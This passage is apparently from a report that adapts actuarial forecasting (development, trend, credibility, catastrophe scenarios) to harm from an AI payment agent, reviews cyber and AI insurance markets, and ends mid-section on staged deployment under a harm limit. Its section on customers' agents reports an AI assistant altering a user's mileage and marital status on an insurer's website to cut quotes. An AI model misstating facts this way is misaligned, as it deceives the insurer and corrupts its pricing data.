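- pure premium = total losses ÷ exposure = frequency × severity

Exposure is the amount of insured activity. In one example, an insurer covers 150,000 cars for a year and receives 7,500 claims costing $18.75 million. Frequency is 0.05 claims per car, severity is $2,500 per claim, and the pure premium (frequency times severity) is $125 per car. For a payment agent, the unit of exposure is one payment. If 8 of every 10,000 payments are wrongful and each wrongful payment costs $10,000 on average, the pure premium is $8 per payment.

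Actuaries usually study trends in frequency and severity separately, because the product of the two, the pure premium, can hide changes in both. If an insurer persuades customers to accept a higher deductible, the part of each loss that they pay themselves, small claims disappear. Frequency falls and average severity rises, but the pure premium may change little. The forgers who split a $9,000 invoice into five would have a similar effect on the invented company. Frequency rises fivefold and severity falls to $1,800, so the total loss is still $9,000, but reviewers now have five forgeries to catch.

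After choosing the frequency and severity trends, the actuary multiplies them to get the trend in pure premium. If frequency falls 1% a year and severity rises 2% a year, pure premium rises about 1% a year (0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 1.01).

### The forecast in outline

Suppose the invented company has records from January to December, when it used the current version of its agent. The company wants to forecast the rate of wrongful payments for the twelve months starting the following July, when a stricter version will take over. All the figures in the table are invented.

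| Step | Calculation | Wrongful payments per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate, without extraordinary events | 64 in 100,000 payments | 6.4 |
| Development | 6.4 × 1.25 | 8.0 |
| Deployment-level adjustment | 8.0 × 0.75 | 6.0 |
| Trend | 6.0 × 1.2^1.5 | 7.89 |
| Credibility | 0.6 × 7.89 + 0.4 × 10 | 8.73 |
| Margin, for a cautious budget | 8.73 + 2.3 | 11.0 |

### Extraordinary events

A single very large loss can distort a forecast, so actuaries take such losses out of the data and put back a long-run average. One of Werner and Modlin's examples caps every claim at $1 million. Over fifteen years, the excess above the cap ranged from nothing to 6.2% of the capped losses in a single year and came to 1.6% overall. The insurer therefore multiplies each year's capped losses by

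1 + (total excess losses ÷ total capped losses) = 1.016,

and one bad year no longer pushes up its prices.

The invented company recorded 94 wrongful payments in all, but 30 of them came from one afternoon when a thief controlled a supplier's email account. The company sets those 30 aside and works with the other 64. It must still add an allowance for such incidents at the end, or its forecast will be too low. Owners of an AI need this allowance even after the developer has fixed the fault behind the last incident, because the next version may have a different fault.

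### Harm that has not come to light yet

A supplier may complain only in spring about a payment that went astray in October. Insurers correct for late reports, and for later changes in the estimated cost of claims they already know about, through development. The common chain-ladder method follows the losses from one year as they age and assumes that newer years will grow in the same proportions:

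final losses = reported losses × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ …,

where each f is the typical growth from one age to the next. In Werner and Modlin's example, the factors from 15 months after the start of the year onwards are 1.50, 1.30, 1.10 and 1.02, which multiply to 2.19. A year with $1.159 million reported at 15 months should therefore end at about $2.54 million.

In the invented company's experience, the final count of wrongful payments is 25% higher than the count at this stage, so 6.4 becomes 8.0. Without this step, the company would compare 6.4 with the fully reported rate of 10 from the year before the agent arrived and conclude that the rate fell by 36%, when it actually fell by 20%.

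Werner and Modlin warn that the chain-ladder assumption can fail when an insurer changes how it handles claims. An AI agent can cause the same problem by finding harm faster. If the agent immediately spots duplicates that staff used to discover months later, the 6.4 might already be 90% of the final figure. The developed rate would then be 7.1, and the old factor of 1.25 would overstate it. The owner could check whether the old pattern still holds by recording, separately for each version, how long each wrongful payment took to discover.

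### A new version as a change of level

Insurers often have to forecast losses using data from when different rules applied. Workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, is a common case because legislators set its benefits. If a law raises the share of wages that injured workers receive from 60% to 65%, past wage benefits would have been 8.3% higher under the new law. Werner and Modlin call this the direct effect. The change may also have an indirect effect, because more workers may file claims and injured workers may take longer to return to work.

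Actuaries restate the past losses with a factor:

adjustment = level of losses under the new rules ÷ average level during the data period.

The owner of an AI can likewise treat each new version as a one-time change in the level of harm. This deployment-level adjustment restates past harm rates as if the version being forecast had been in use at the time. Suppose the invented company runs the stricter version on last year's payments and finds that it would have stopped a quarter of the wrongful ones. The company then multiplies the past harm rate of 8.0 by a factor of 0.75, which gives 6.0.

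The average in the formula matters if the version changed partway through the data. If the stricter version had already handled the last quarter of the year's payments, the average level would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. The factor would then be 0.75 ÷ 0.9375 = 0.80, because the data would already reflect part of the improvement.

Rerunning old payments measures only the new version's direct effect, not how forgers and reviewers react to it. If these reactions cancelled a quarter of the gain, the factor would be 0.81 and the restated rate 6.5. Werner and Modlin say actuaries may have to estimate such indirect effects by judgement. That is a serious limitation for an AI agent, and a staggered rollout of the new version gives better evidence than a rerun.

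### Trend and its period

Trend is the adjustment for gradual change between the data period and the forecast period, from causes such as inflation or changing court practice. If the harm rate changes by a proportion r each year for t years, the factor is

(1 + r)^t.

Actuaries also use linear trends, which add or subtract a fixed amount each year, but a falling linear trend eventually predicts a rate below zero.

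The period t is the time in years from the average date of the harm in the data to the average date of the harm in the forecast. The invented company's data have an average date of 1 July. The forecast year starts the following July, so its average date is 1 January, eighteen months after the data's average date, and t is 1.5.

Actuaries restate their data to a single benefit level before they measure a trend, so that a change in the law doesn't look like a gradual trend. For the same reason, r should include only outside drift. In the holdout comparison described earlier, outside drift raised the invented company's rate from 10 to 12 in a year, so r is 20%. The forecast becomes 6.0 × 1.2^1.5 = 7.89.

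Two annual rates are weak evidence of a trend. With each rate based on 100,000 payments, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from an 8% fall to a 56% rise. Over eighteen months, that range alone gives projections from 5.3 to 11.7.

A longer series helps, but the actuary still has to choose which part of it to use. Werner and Modlin fit trends to twenty quarterly figures for an insurer's pure premium. The trend across all twenty is a fall of 1.2% a year, but across the latest four it is a rise of 1.9% a year.

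An actuary who expects the future trend to differ from the past one can apply the two rates in turn. If the invented company expected drift of 20% a year for the first six months and 10% over the following year, its projection would be 6.0 × 1.2^0.5 × 1.1 = 7.23.

Werner and Modlin explain that trend and development correct for different things, so using both does not correct for the same thing twice. Trend moves the average payment from July to January of the forecast year. Development then allows for the months that pass before anyone discovers that the January payment was wrongful.

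### What ASOP No. 13 requires

*Trending Procedures in Property/Casualty Insurance* (Actuarial Standards Board, 2009), or ASOP No. 13, is the professional standard on trend for American actuaries. It applies only to actuaries' work, whether for insurers or for organisations that cover their own losses, so following it would be voluntary for most owners of a harm model.

Under the standard, the actuary should identify what the trend is for and choose data and methods that suit that purpose. The actuary should consider how much weight the data deserve, how they relate to the quantity being forecast, and any known distortions in them. Other considerations are economic and social influences and their timing, the lengths of the data and forecast periods, and any change in the mix of cases between the two periods. The actuary should then check that the result is reasonable and keep records that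 would let another actuary assess the work. Reports should disclose adjustments that may materially affect the conclusions and any material changes of method since the previous analysis.

The standard's list of possible distortions includes coverage changes, one-off events and changes in how insurers handle claims. According to an appendix on current practice, actuaries use judgement about sudden changes that past data do not yet reflect, such as a reform of the law on injury lawsuits. A version change within the invented company's data would be a distortion of the kind listed, and next July's stricter version resembles the legal reform.

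ASOP No. 13 contains no formula for either case. When commentators asked for guidance on specific methods, the Actuarial Standards Board replied that such guidance would be too difficult to keep up to date. The Board's *Estimating Future Costs for Prospective Property/Casualty Risk Transfer and Risk Retention* (2017), or ASOP No. 53, supports the restating step more clearly. Under that standard, the actuary should consider adjusting past data for legal, operational and other changes so that all the data reflect the conditions expected in the forecast period.

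The Board also declined to require actuaries to show a causal link between outside data and the losses they forecast. That may be too permissive for a harm model, because national figures on invoice fraud might track a company's own rate for years and then stop tracking it once the company's agent changes which invoices forgers send.

The 2009 text of ASOP No. 13 still appears to be in force. The Actuarial Standards Board lists it as adopted and last revised in May 2011, in a revision that updated the wording on departures from the standard. The Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes work on four other casualty standards, Nos. 20, 30, 39 and 43. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Casualty Quarterly, Spring 2026* (2026) reports new drafts of Nos. 30 and 39 but not of No. 13.

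### Credibility and a margin

One company's data may be too few to trust on their own. Actuaries then blend their own projection with a related estimate:

forecast = Z × own projection + (1 − Z) × related estimate.

Z is the credibility weight, between 0 and 1. Werner and Modlin say that the related estimate should be accurate, unbiased, independent of the company's own data and logically connected to what the company is forecasting. Suppose the invented company's insurer expects a rate of 10 per 10,000 next year at similar companies with payment agents. The company's own rate before deployment was also 10, but it would be a poor related estimate because it doesn't reflect the agent or two and a half years of outside drift.

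There are several ways to set Z. If the two estimates have independent errors and neither is biased, the most accurate blend uses

Z = V_related ÷ (V_related + V_own),

where V is the variance of each estimate's error. Sampling error alone gives the company's projection of 7.89 a standard error of about 1.9, most of it from the trend. Suppose doubts about the other factors raise that to 2.0, a variance of 4, and the insurer's figure has a variance of 6. Then Z = 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.6, and the forecast is 0.6 × 7.89 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.73.

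The company should check whether the insurer's figure is biased. Werner and Modlin make a similar point about insurers that borrow competitors' rates, since competitors may select customers and handle claims differently. Companies with payment agents may likewise differ in how many payments their staff review.

The 8.73 is an average outcome, so the real rate has a good chance of exceeding it. Under ASOP No. 53, the actuary should choose the type of estimate according to its use. It may be the mean, the mean plus a margin for risk, or a percentile, meaning a level that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. A simple margin is

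margin = k × standard error of the outcome.

The blended forecast has a standard error of 1.55, and chance variation in next year's 100,000 payments raises it to about 1.8. For a budget that should be enough in nine years out of ten, k is about 1.28, so the margin is 2.3 and the budget is 11.0 wrongful payments per 10,000. The company should keep the margin separate from the forecast, because it might reject a safer new version if it added the margin to that version's forecast but not to the old one's.

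To forecast losses in money, the company also needs to project severity, the average cost of a wrongful payment. If severity is now $10,000 and grows by 5% a year, it will be $10,759 after eighteen months. Multiplying that by the projected frequency of 8.73 per 10,000 gives an expected loss of $9.39 per payment.

### Counting the deployment twice

A simpler method would project the company's overall trend forward. Wrongful payments fell from 10 to 8 per 10,000 in one year, so if the rate kept falling by 20% a year, it would be 8.0 × 0.8^1.5 = 5.72 eighteen months later. If the company then also applied the factor for the stricter version, it would get 4.29. The full method gives 7.89 at the same stage, before credibility weighting. With the simpler method, the company would expect 43 wrongful payments in 100,000 when it should expect 79.

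As the holdout comparison showed, the raw fall combines outside drift with the effect of launching the agent, which cut the rate from 12 to 8. That gain happened once, and the 8.0 already includes it. Projecting the raw fall forward assumes the gain will recur, and adding the version factor then counts deployment twice, as a trend and as a change of level. Werner and Modlin warn actuaries about the same mistake with benefit changes, which can enter a projection through both the trend and the restated losses.

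If the present version had been in use in the earlier year, that year's rate would have been 10 × 8/12 = 6.67. With both years adjusted to the present version, the rate rose 20%, from 6.67 to 8.0, even though the raw rate fell 20%.

Credibility weighting makes the mistake harder to notice, because blending the 4.29 with the insurer's figure of 10 gives 6.58, which looks like a plausible forecast.

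Improvements to the AI arguably belong in the trend, since insurers include gradual advances in safety technology in theirs. If a developer releases small updates every few weeks, measuring a separate factor for each may be impossible, and a trend fitted to many updates could be the better guide. The owner must then leave out the separate factors for those updates. The trend will be wrong if the updates stop or one of them makes the agent worse, so a large update still needs its own factor.

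### Where the analogy is weak

Treating a new AI version like a change in benefits is an analogy that no insurance standard endorses. A benefit law sets out what each injured worker will receive, so an actuary can calculate its direct effect from past claims. Nobody has an equivalent list of what a new AI version will do. A stricter version may stop more forged invoices but also introduce a new type of error, which rerunning old payments can't reveal because the new version never handled them live.

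Multiplying the factors also assumes that they don't affect one another. The invented company measured outside drift on payments that staff made by hand. Forgers who have studied the agent may increase their attacks on it faster than their attacks on staff, and then 20% is too low for the agent's payments. The company can check by comparing the harm rates of the two groups of payments every few months. If the gap between the rates keeps changing, no single version factor will fit.

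Another difference is that an insurer's forecast affects its losses mainly through the price, which influences who buys cover. At the invented company, the forecast also determines staffing, as in the retraining example. Suppose managers staffed last year's review desk for a rate of 8, that the forecast of 8.73 assumes the same staffing, and that the feedback strength b is again −0.5. Publishing 8.73 leads them to add reviewers, which lowers the real rate to 8.37. To find a forecast f that stays correct after they react, the company solves

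f = 8.73 − 0.5 × (f − 8),

which gives 8.49. The correction is small here because the forecast is close to the rate that managers were already using. It would be much larger if the forecast had doubled.

The margin also has a weakness, because its formula assumes that wrongful payments occur more or less independently, and one fault in the agent can affect thousands of payments on the same day. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) raises the related concern that insurers using the same AI models come to depend on shared predictions and providers. Blier-Wong also advises insurers to keep the model version and test results behind each estimate, so that they can trace why an estimate changed. An owner needs a log of versions to calculate a deployment-level adjustment.

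Insurers' loss models have gone out of date, as the next section describes, so the procedure does not guarantee accuracy even in insurance. It mainly helps the owner of a harm model by making each assumption a separate number that someone can check. A model retrained on all the data at once would combine the effects of late reports, version changes and outside drift in one figure.

### Rare and severe harms

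These methods work best for harm that happens often. The invented company set aside the incident in which a thief made 30 wrongful payments through a supplier's email account. The incident cost $300,000, or $10,000 per payment. If it was the only such incident in ten years of 100,000 payments each, the average cost is $0.30 per payment. But one event is compatible with a true average from less than $0.01 to $1.67. Nine of the ten years also predate the agent, so they contain no evidence about mass errors that the agent itself might make.

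Past data provide even less information about the trend. Suppose another company had one severe incident in its first five years and two in the next five. The observed rate doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 90% fall to a more than hundredfold rise.

Insurers faced this problem after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994, which showed how little they could learn about such events from their own records. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Treatment of Catastrophe or Extreme Event Losses in Future Cost Estimates* (2026), a draft revision of ASOP No. 39, now includes cyber attacks and pandemics among catastrophes. The Board says that actuaries often need much longer records for catastrophes, which magnifies small errors in the trend. Adjusting a twenty-year-old loss for a trend of 3% a year multiplies it by 1.81, while a trend of 5% a year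 multiplies it by 2.65, nearly 50% more.

The trend for ordinary harm is not a safe substitute for the trend in large losses. In an example from Werner and Modlin, five claims each grow by 10%. The part of the losses below $25,000 grows by 3.5% and the part above it by 31%, because the larger claims had already passed that limit. The version factor for ordinary harm may not apply to large losses either. For example, a stricter agent that stops a quarter of ordinary forgeries might do nothing against a thief who controls a supplier's real email account.

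When past data are insufficient, the draft directs actuaries to consider catastrophe models, which include computer simulations of many possible events and simpler analyses of a single scenario. An actuary may also use past data for losses up to a cap and a model for losses above it, and should consider comparing more than one model. For fast-changing dangers such as cyber attacks, the actuary should take into account how relevant models and past experience still are. The American Academy of Actuaries says cyber risk remains difficult to evaluate even as the data grow, partly because the exposure keeps changing. AI agents that receive new versions every few months probably present the same difficulty.

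The invented company could start with one scenario, in which a thief changes the bank details of its largest supplier and the agent pays $2 million before anyone notices. If staff and outside experts put the chance at 1% to 5% a year, the expected loss is $20,000 to $100,000 a year, or $0.20 to $1.00 per payment. The company should add this amount after the trend step, because the estimate is already for the forecast year and trending it would adjust it twice.

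If the scenario happened, it would cost more than twice the $939,000 that the company expects to lose in a normal year. It looks minor in the average because it adds at most $1.00 to the $9.39 expected from ordinary wrongful payments. The company should report the scenario's size and estimated chance alongside the average, and say that the chance is based on judgement.

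## What happened when insurers' own loss models went out of date

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, data theft and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays the attacker. In 2020, American cyber insurers' losses rose much faster than their prices. *Ransomware and Aggregation Issues Call for New Approaches to Cyber Risk*, by the insurance credit-rating agency AM Best, reports that the loss ratio, which is losses divided by premiums, rose from 44.8% in 2019 to 67.8% in 2020. AM Best found an increase at 15 of the 20 largest cyber insurers, so a few careless companies can't explain the overall rise.

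### How ransomware overtook the prices

An insurer that watched only the number of claims would have had little warning of rising losses. Claims rose 18% in 2020, but the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators, shows that the number of policies rose 21%, so claims per policy fell slightly. Multiplying each year's loss ratio by its premiums suggests that total losses rose by about 86%, which would mean that the average claim cost over 50% more than the year before.

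Part of the cause was outside insurance. According to Reinsurance News, the pandemic had led staff to work from home, where many organisations had weaker security.

The table shows how the market responded. The average premium is NAIC's total for premiums divided by its total for policies.

| Year | Loss ratio | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44.8% | $680 |
| 2020 | 67.8% | $690 |
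| 2021 | Slightly below 2020 | $1,280 |
| 2022 | About the 2019 level | $1,849 |
| 2023 | Slightly below 2024 | $1,659 |
| 2024 | 48.7% | $1,621 |

The average premium rose 85% in 2021, but the loss ratio hardly moved. AM Best's *Hardened U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Here to Stay* (2022) notes that claims rose another 16% that year. Higher prices also take effect gradually, because each policy keeps its old price until renewal. The ratio returned to its 2019 level in 2022, according to figures from the broker Aon in ProgramBusiness' *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022*.

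The correction therefore took about two years, less time than insurers needed to collect good data, so they had to set the new prices largely by judgement. AM Best judged in its analysis of the 2024 results that ransomware claims had only then become numerous enough for traditional actuarial analysis, five years after the attacks accelerated (Risk & Insurance, *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Records First-Ever Premium Decline*).

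### How much the insurers' own demands helped

A loss ratio falls when prices rise, even if harm stays the same. Although the loss ratio fell between 2020 and 2022, losses per policy (the loss ratio times the average premium) rose from about $470 to $830. The second figure is probably too high, because insurers count each premium gradually over the policy's term, but a rough correction still leaves a rise of about 60%. Some of the rise came from customers buying more cover, so it doesn't mean that each company had become that much more likely to suffer an attack.

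Aon's figures for 2022 suggest that higher prices lowered cyber insurers' loss ratios more than fewer claims did. For policies that cover only cyber risks, the premium per policy rose 45% and claim frequency fell 12%. If the average cost of a claim had stayed the same, the loss ratio would have dropped to 0.88/1.45, or 61% of its previous level. The price rise alone would have taken it to 69%. On a logarithmic scale, price accounts for about three-quarters of the fall to 61%, and fewer claims for the rest. For cyber cover sold as part of a wider policy, price accounts for about 85%. *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends* reports that Aon also attributed the large drop in the loss ratio among big customers to higher premiums per policy.

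Security controls may explain part of the fall in claim frequency. Insurers came to expect multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-in, and many gave discounts of up to 25% for strong security. But frequency would also have fallen if customers had accepted higher deductibles, or if companies had fixed their home-working arrangements without pressure from insurers.

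*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the controls made a difference. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst 25% of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, and the paper infers that disciplined insurers had fewer and smaller claims. This is weak evidence, because the gap would have grown even more, to about 80 points, if every insurer's ratio had risen in proportion to the market's. Sorting insurers by their results would also produce a gap if they differed only in luck.

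Their better evidence is a survey of German businesses, which found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. Because the survey compares growth in losses, it matters less whether insured companies were safer from the start. Insurers may still have dropped their riskiest customers during those years, and attackers may have moved to uninsured companies, a form of the spillover described earlier. The controls probably reduced losses, but nobody introduced them in random order, so their share of the improvement is unknown.

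### Whether cover for ransoms feeds attacks

Critics argue that insuring ransom payments encourages crime. Victims have less reason to refuse when the insurer covers most of the ransom, and each payment makes the next attack more attractive. Trout and colleagues call this third-party moral hazard, because the insurance changes the behaviour of criminals who are not party to the contract. They acknowledge that scholars generally doubt cyber insurers reduce harm, partly for this reason.

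Defenders of the cover can respond by pointing to the help that comes with it. The NAIC cites industry figures suggesting that professional negotiators can cut ransom payments by 64% and avoid payment in 70% of cases. In NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study*, the average ransom demand in claims from smaller companies between 2020 and 2024 was $3.0 million, and the average payment was $1.2 million.

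These figures describe what happens after an attack, but the critics are concerned about how many attacks occur. The German survey can't be used to test that concern either, because if ransom payments draw more gangs into the business, the gangs will attack uninsured companies too, and losses will rise for insured and uninsured companies alike. A fair test would have to compare whole countries or industries with different rules on ransom cover.

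### Losses that rise while prices fall

By 2025 the loss ratio had risen again, to 53.0%. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that insurers still cut prices in early 2026, for the eighth quarter in a row. An AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News that the earlier ransomware surge had raised prices immediately, but that this time price cuts were accelerating as losses rose.

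Competition is a more likely reason for this than out-of-date models, since the insurers can see their own loss ratios and one that raises its prices alone may lose customers. The owner of a harm model can face a similar problem if managers accept a higher estimate of harm but keep expanding the AI's work because their rivals are expanding theirs.

Market averages can also hide where losses are growing. Claims data from the insurer Chubb, reported by Insurance Journal (2026), show that the average cost of a claim stayed stable for small companies but rose considerably for medium-sized ones and even more for large ones. Claim counts are hard to interpret too. NAIC reports that claims rose by almost 40% in 2024 while the number of policies stayed flat. But it changed its reporting form that year, and insurers closed almost three claims without payment for every one they paid.

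### Safer cars with more expensive repairs

Motor insurers have helped reduce harm, but slowly. American insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in crashes. According to Trout and colleagues, the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and much of the improvement came from design changes prompted by the ratings. Such gradual changes give actuaries time to measure the trend and adjust prices.

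The effect of driver-assistance technology, such as automatic emergency braking, is harder to project because the technology can reduce the frequency of claims while increasing their severity. It can prevent crashes, but its cameras and sensors are often in windscreens and bumpers, which makes repairs more expensive.

In an invented example, an insurer starts with 5 claims a year per 100 cars at an average of $2,500, or $125 per car. Over five years, the technology cuts claims to 4 per 100 cars, and the average repair rises to $3,125. The cost per car is still $125, so a model that tracked only total cost per car would find no trend. Suppose every car then has the technology, so claims stop falling, but repair costs keep rising at the same pace. Three years later the cost per car is $143, while the model still predicts $125. An AI agent's harm model could make the same error if updates make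 the agent's mistakes rarer but more expensive.

Even when actuaries separate frequency from severity, a technology that mainly prevents minor crashes can mislead them, because it raises the average cost of a claim without making any repair more expensive. In the invented example, the five original claims cost $12,500 in total. If the technology prevents one that would have cost $1,000, the other four average $2,875, 15% more than before. An actuary who mistook this for inflation in repair costs would project it forward indefinitely.

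Some insurers use a device or phone app to record how people drive, and offer discounts to careful drivers. Monitored drivers may have fewer crashes because monitoring makes them more careful, or because careful drivers are more willing to accept it. In the second case, extending monitoring to everyone would prevent no crashes. An insurer could find out by offering monitoring to a random half of its customers and comparing the crash rates of the two halves, counting customers who declined the offer in the half that received it.

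### Cover for harms caused by AI

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that never mention AI. Insurers had not priced that risk, and some began to exclude it. TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025) reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought regulators' permission to limit their AI cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed. A few specialists now sell explicit AI cover, with limits of up to $50 million.

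The insurers acted faster than they had on ransomware, before most of the losses they feared had occurred. But an exclusion moves losses from the insurer to the customer without reducing them, and it deprives the insurer of claims data. An insurer that excludes AI harms for five years may know little more about their cost at the end than it did at the start.

### Whether past claims can price AI agents

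Insurers usually enter a new market by offering limited cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI agents, because agents change too fast for models based on past data. They estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months, which means an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. Useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the data describe agents much less capable than those in use. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, maintains a standard for testing AI agents, so it stands to gain if insurers rely on tests.

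Actuaries can still use past data when risk changes fast, as long as the trend is steady. Trout and colleagues' index suggests that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they consider the data too noisy, and the period too short, to support strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, citing a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 and lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Past claims are a poor guide to such changes in what agents do, even if the rate of ordinary mistakes changes steadily.

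Another obstacle is that many customers rely on the same few AI models, so one fault could affect them all at once. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* why selling more policies doesn't remove this risk. Suppose the average loss per customer is $10,000 in an ordinary year and $1 million in a year with a shared failure, which has a 1% chance of happening. The long-run average is $19,900, but an insurer using only claims from ordinary years would estimate about half that, however many customers it had.

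### Prices based on tests, scenarios and monitoring

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers estimate the probability of harm by testing each agent under realistic conditions. Deliberate attacks on the agent would show how severe the harm could be. The basic premium is then

probability × severity × amount of use ÷ (1 − profit margin),

with further adjustments for safeguards, industry and the risk of shared failures. Suppose the invented company's agent makes 12 wrongful payments in 20,000 tests, or 6 per 10,000. With 100,000 real payments a year and an average loss of $10,000, the expected loss is $600,000. A 10% profit margin raises the premium to about $667,000.

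Insurers can test the current version of the agent before any claim is made. The results can be imprecise, since 12 failures are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 10 per 10,000. The tests also include only attacks the testers thought of, whereas real forgers adapt. Trout and colleagues expect frequent audits in the market's early stage to reveal which tests best predict claims, so for now insurers would rely on tests whose predictive value is largely unproven.

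Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, recommends scenarios and stress tests, and notes that cyber insurers used such methods before they had much claims data. Those insurers still failed to anticipate the losses of 2020. Nuclear insurers did better, though reactors changed far more slowly than AI agents do. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which later proved roughly right, while a government report estimated 1 in 20,000.

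Xu and colleagues propose setting the premium for each task from a record of the agent's actions, the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. On simulated customers, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The researchers' own rules generated the losses, so the result shows how much information a price based only on the product leaves out, but not how well the method predicts real claims. On 5,000 records from coding agents, the method's risk score had an AUC of only 0.637. The researchers stress that an accurate premium only transfers a loss, and that preventing it requires stopping or reviewing the action in time.

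In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) propose letting the insurer set the threshold score at which a model raises an alarm. In their breast-cancer example, a missed cancer can lead to a payment of nearly $1 million, while a false alarm costs about $1,200. Extreme losses can be up to four times as large when the threshold is chosen for accuracy as when it is chosen to limit those losses. By setting the threshold, the insurer's contract would directly change the harm rate. They also find that only retraining, not adjusting the threshold, can restore a model that has deteriorated.

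Their rule for the length of a contract would also help an owner decide how often to recheck a harm model. The contract should end when the cost of renewing it equals the extra risk that renewal would avoid. In a simple version, a check costs K and expected losses grow by g per month for every month since the last check. After T months the accumulated extra loss is gT²/2, so the best interval is

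T = √(2K/g).

If a check costs $18,000 and g is $1,000, the company should check every six months. If losses grow four times as fast, it should check every three months. The calculation assumes steady deterioration, so the company also needs monitoring between checks to catch sudden changes. Trout and colleagues suggest tracking how much customers use their agents, which model versions they run and whether they have switched off safeguards.

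Trout and colleagues object to relying on past claims alone, so the dispute over using them is narrower than it seems. An insurer could use the test result as the outside estimate in a credibility formula and give claims more weight as they accumulate. The insurer would lower that weight again after a major new version.

### Customers' agents and the insurers' data

AI agents can also make insurers' data less reliable. In Actuarial Review (2026), the actuarial consultant Samiksha Padiyar describes asking Google's Gemini to find cheaper car insurance. Gemini varied details such as commuting distance and marital status on a large insurer's website, and completed 32 quotes overnight. The lowest quote for Padiyar was $716 a month, against $962 for her true details. A second driver's quote fell from $609 to $549.

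The experiment covered two drivers and one website, and the insurer might have corrected the prices before selling a policy. But if Padiyar bought cover at the lower price and drove as before, the insurer would collect 26% less for the same risk. A loss ratio of 50% on drivers like her would rise to 67%, close to the level cyber insurers reached in 2020, even if crashes did not change.

The damage to the insurer's data could last longer than the loss of premium. If many customers understate their mileage, drivers recorded as low-mileage will have as many crashes as those recorded as high-mileage. A model retrained on those records will give mileage less weight and overcharge people who actually drive little. Some of them may leave, which would raise the average risk of the remaining customers. The insurer's quotes prompt the misreporting by revealing which answers lower the price. Recording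 actual mileage would help, but other answers, such as what the car is mainly used for, are harder to verify.

Padiyar also expects AI to help customers and their lawyers contest claims. More disputes would delay settlements and raise legal costs, so the development factors that insurers estimated from older claims would be too low. An insurer could mistake the delay for an improvement, because recent years would look inexpensive until the disputed claims were settled.

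## Expanding a deployment in steps under a harm limit

The owner of an AI can start with a small deployment in which people review most of the AI's work, then have them review less of it as long as harm stays under a fixed limit. But each cut in review can itself change the harm rate.

Suppose the invented company sends the 60% of payments with the highest harm scores to a reviewer. It will accept at most 10 wrongful payments per 10,000 going out unreviewed. Its records show that if it had reviewed only 30%, the rate would have been 6. Even with 2 added for sampling error, that is under the limit, so the company cuts reviews to 30%. The calculation was right about the old payments, but forgers notice the cut and send more forged invoices, and the rate rises to 12.

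*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) bounds this kind of failure. The paper studies prediction sets, which list the possible outcomes of a case and should contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. If deployment changes the distribution of cases, that probability falls by at most the largest change in the probability of any event. For example, if no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, the sets still contain the true outcome with at least 87% probability. The bound gives little reassurance about rare harms, because a change of only 0.1 percentage points can double a rate of 10 per 10,000.

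### How Performative Risk Control checks each step

In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure that accounts for the deployment effect before each step. It adjusts a single setting, λ, where a higher value means more caution. In the payment example, λ is the share of payments sent for review.

1. Start at a setting known to be safe, such as λ = 1, where a person reviews every payment.
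2. Use that setting and collect the outcomes of n cases.
3. Move to the lowest λ that passes the check below.
4. Collect new outcomes there and repeat, until the next step would be too short to be worth taking.

The check is

measured loss + c + τ × (present λ − new λ) ≤ α.

The measured loss is the harm rate the new setting would have had among the cases just collected. For the company, it counts the wrongful payments that went out unreviewed and those that reviewers caught but would no longer see under the new setting. The margin c covers sampling error, and α is the limit. The last term on the left is the guard, an allowance for the extra harm the step itself may cause. It grows with the length of the step at a rate τ, which the owner chooses.

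The guarantee depends on sensitivity, which also appeared in the convergence condition for retraining. Here ε limits how far the distribution of losses can move per unit change in λ, so people's reactions to a step can raise the harm rate by at most ε times its length. Any step that passes the check then satisfies

real harm ≤ α − (τ − ε) × step length,

unless the sampling error exceeds the margin. If τ is at least as large as ε, harm stays within the limit.

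Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting used along the way stays within the limit. The last one is also not much too cautious, because its harm rate is at least α − Δα. The owner chooses δ and Δα in advance. The procedure stops after a step shorter than

Δλ = (Δα − 2c)/(2τ).

Every earlier step is longer than this, so the number of rounds is limited. If the owner asks for a Δα that the amount of data can't support, the procedure stays at the safe setting.

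### Two possible moves for the payment company

The company believes that a ten-point cut in reviews could attract at most 3 extra wrongful payments per 10,000, so τ is 30 per 10,000. It considers two moves from λ = 0.6, with all rates per 10,000:

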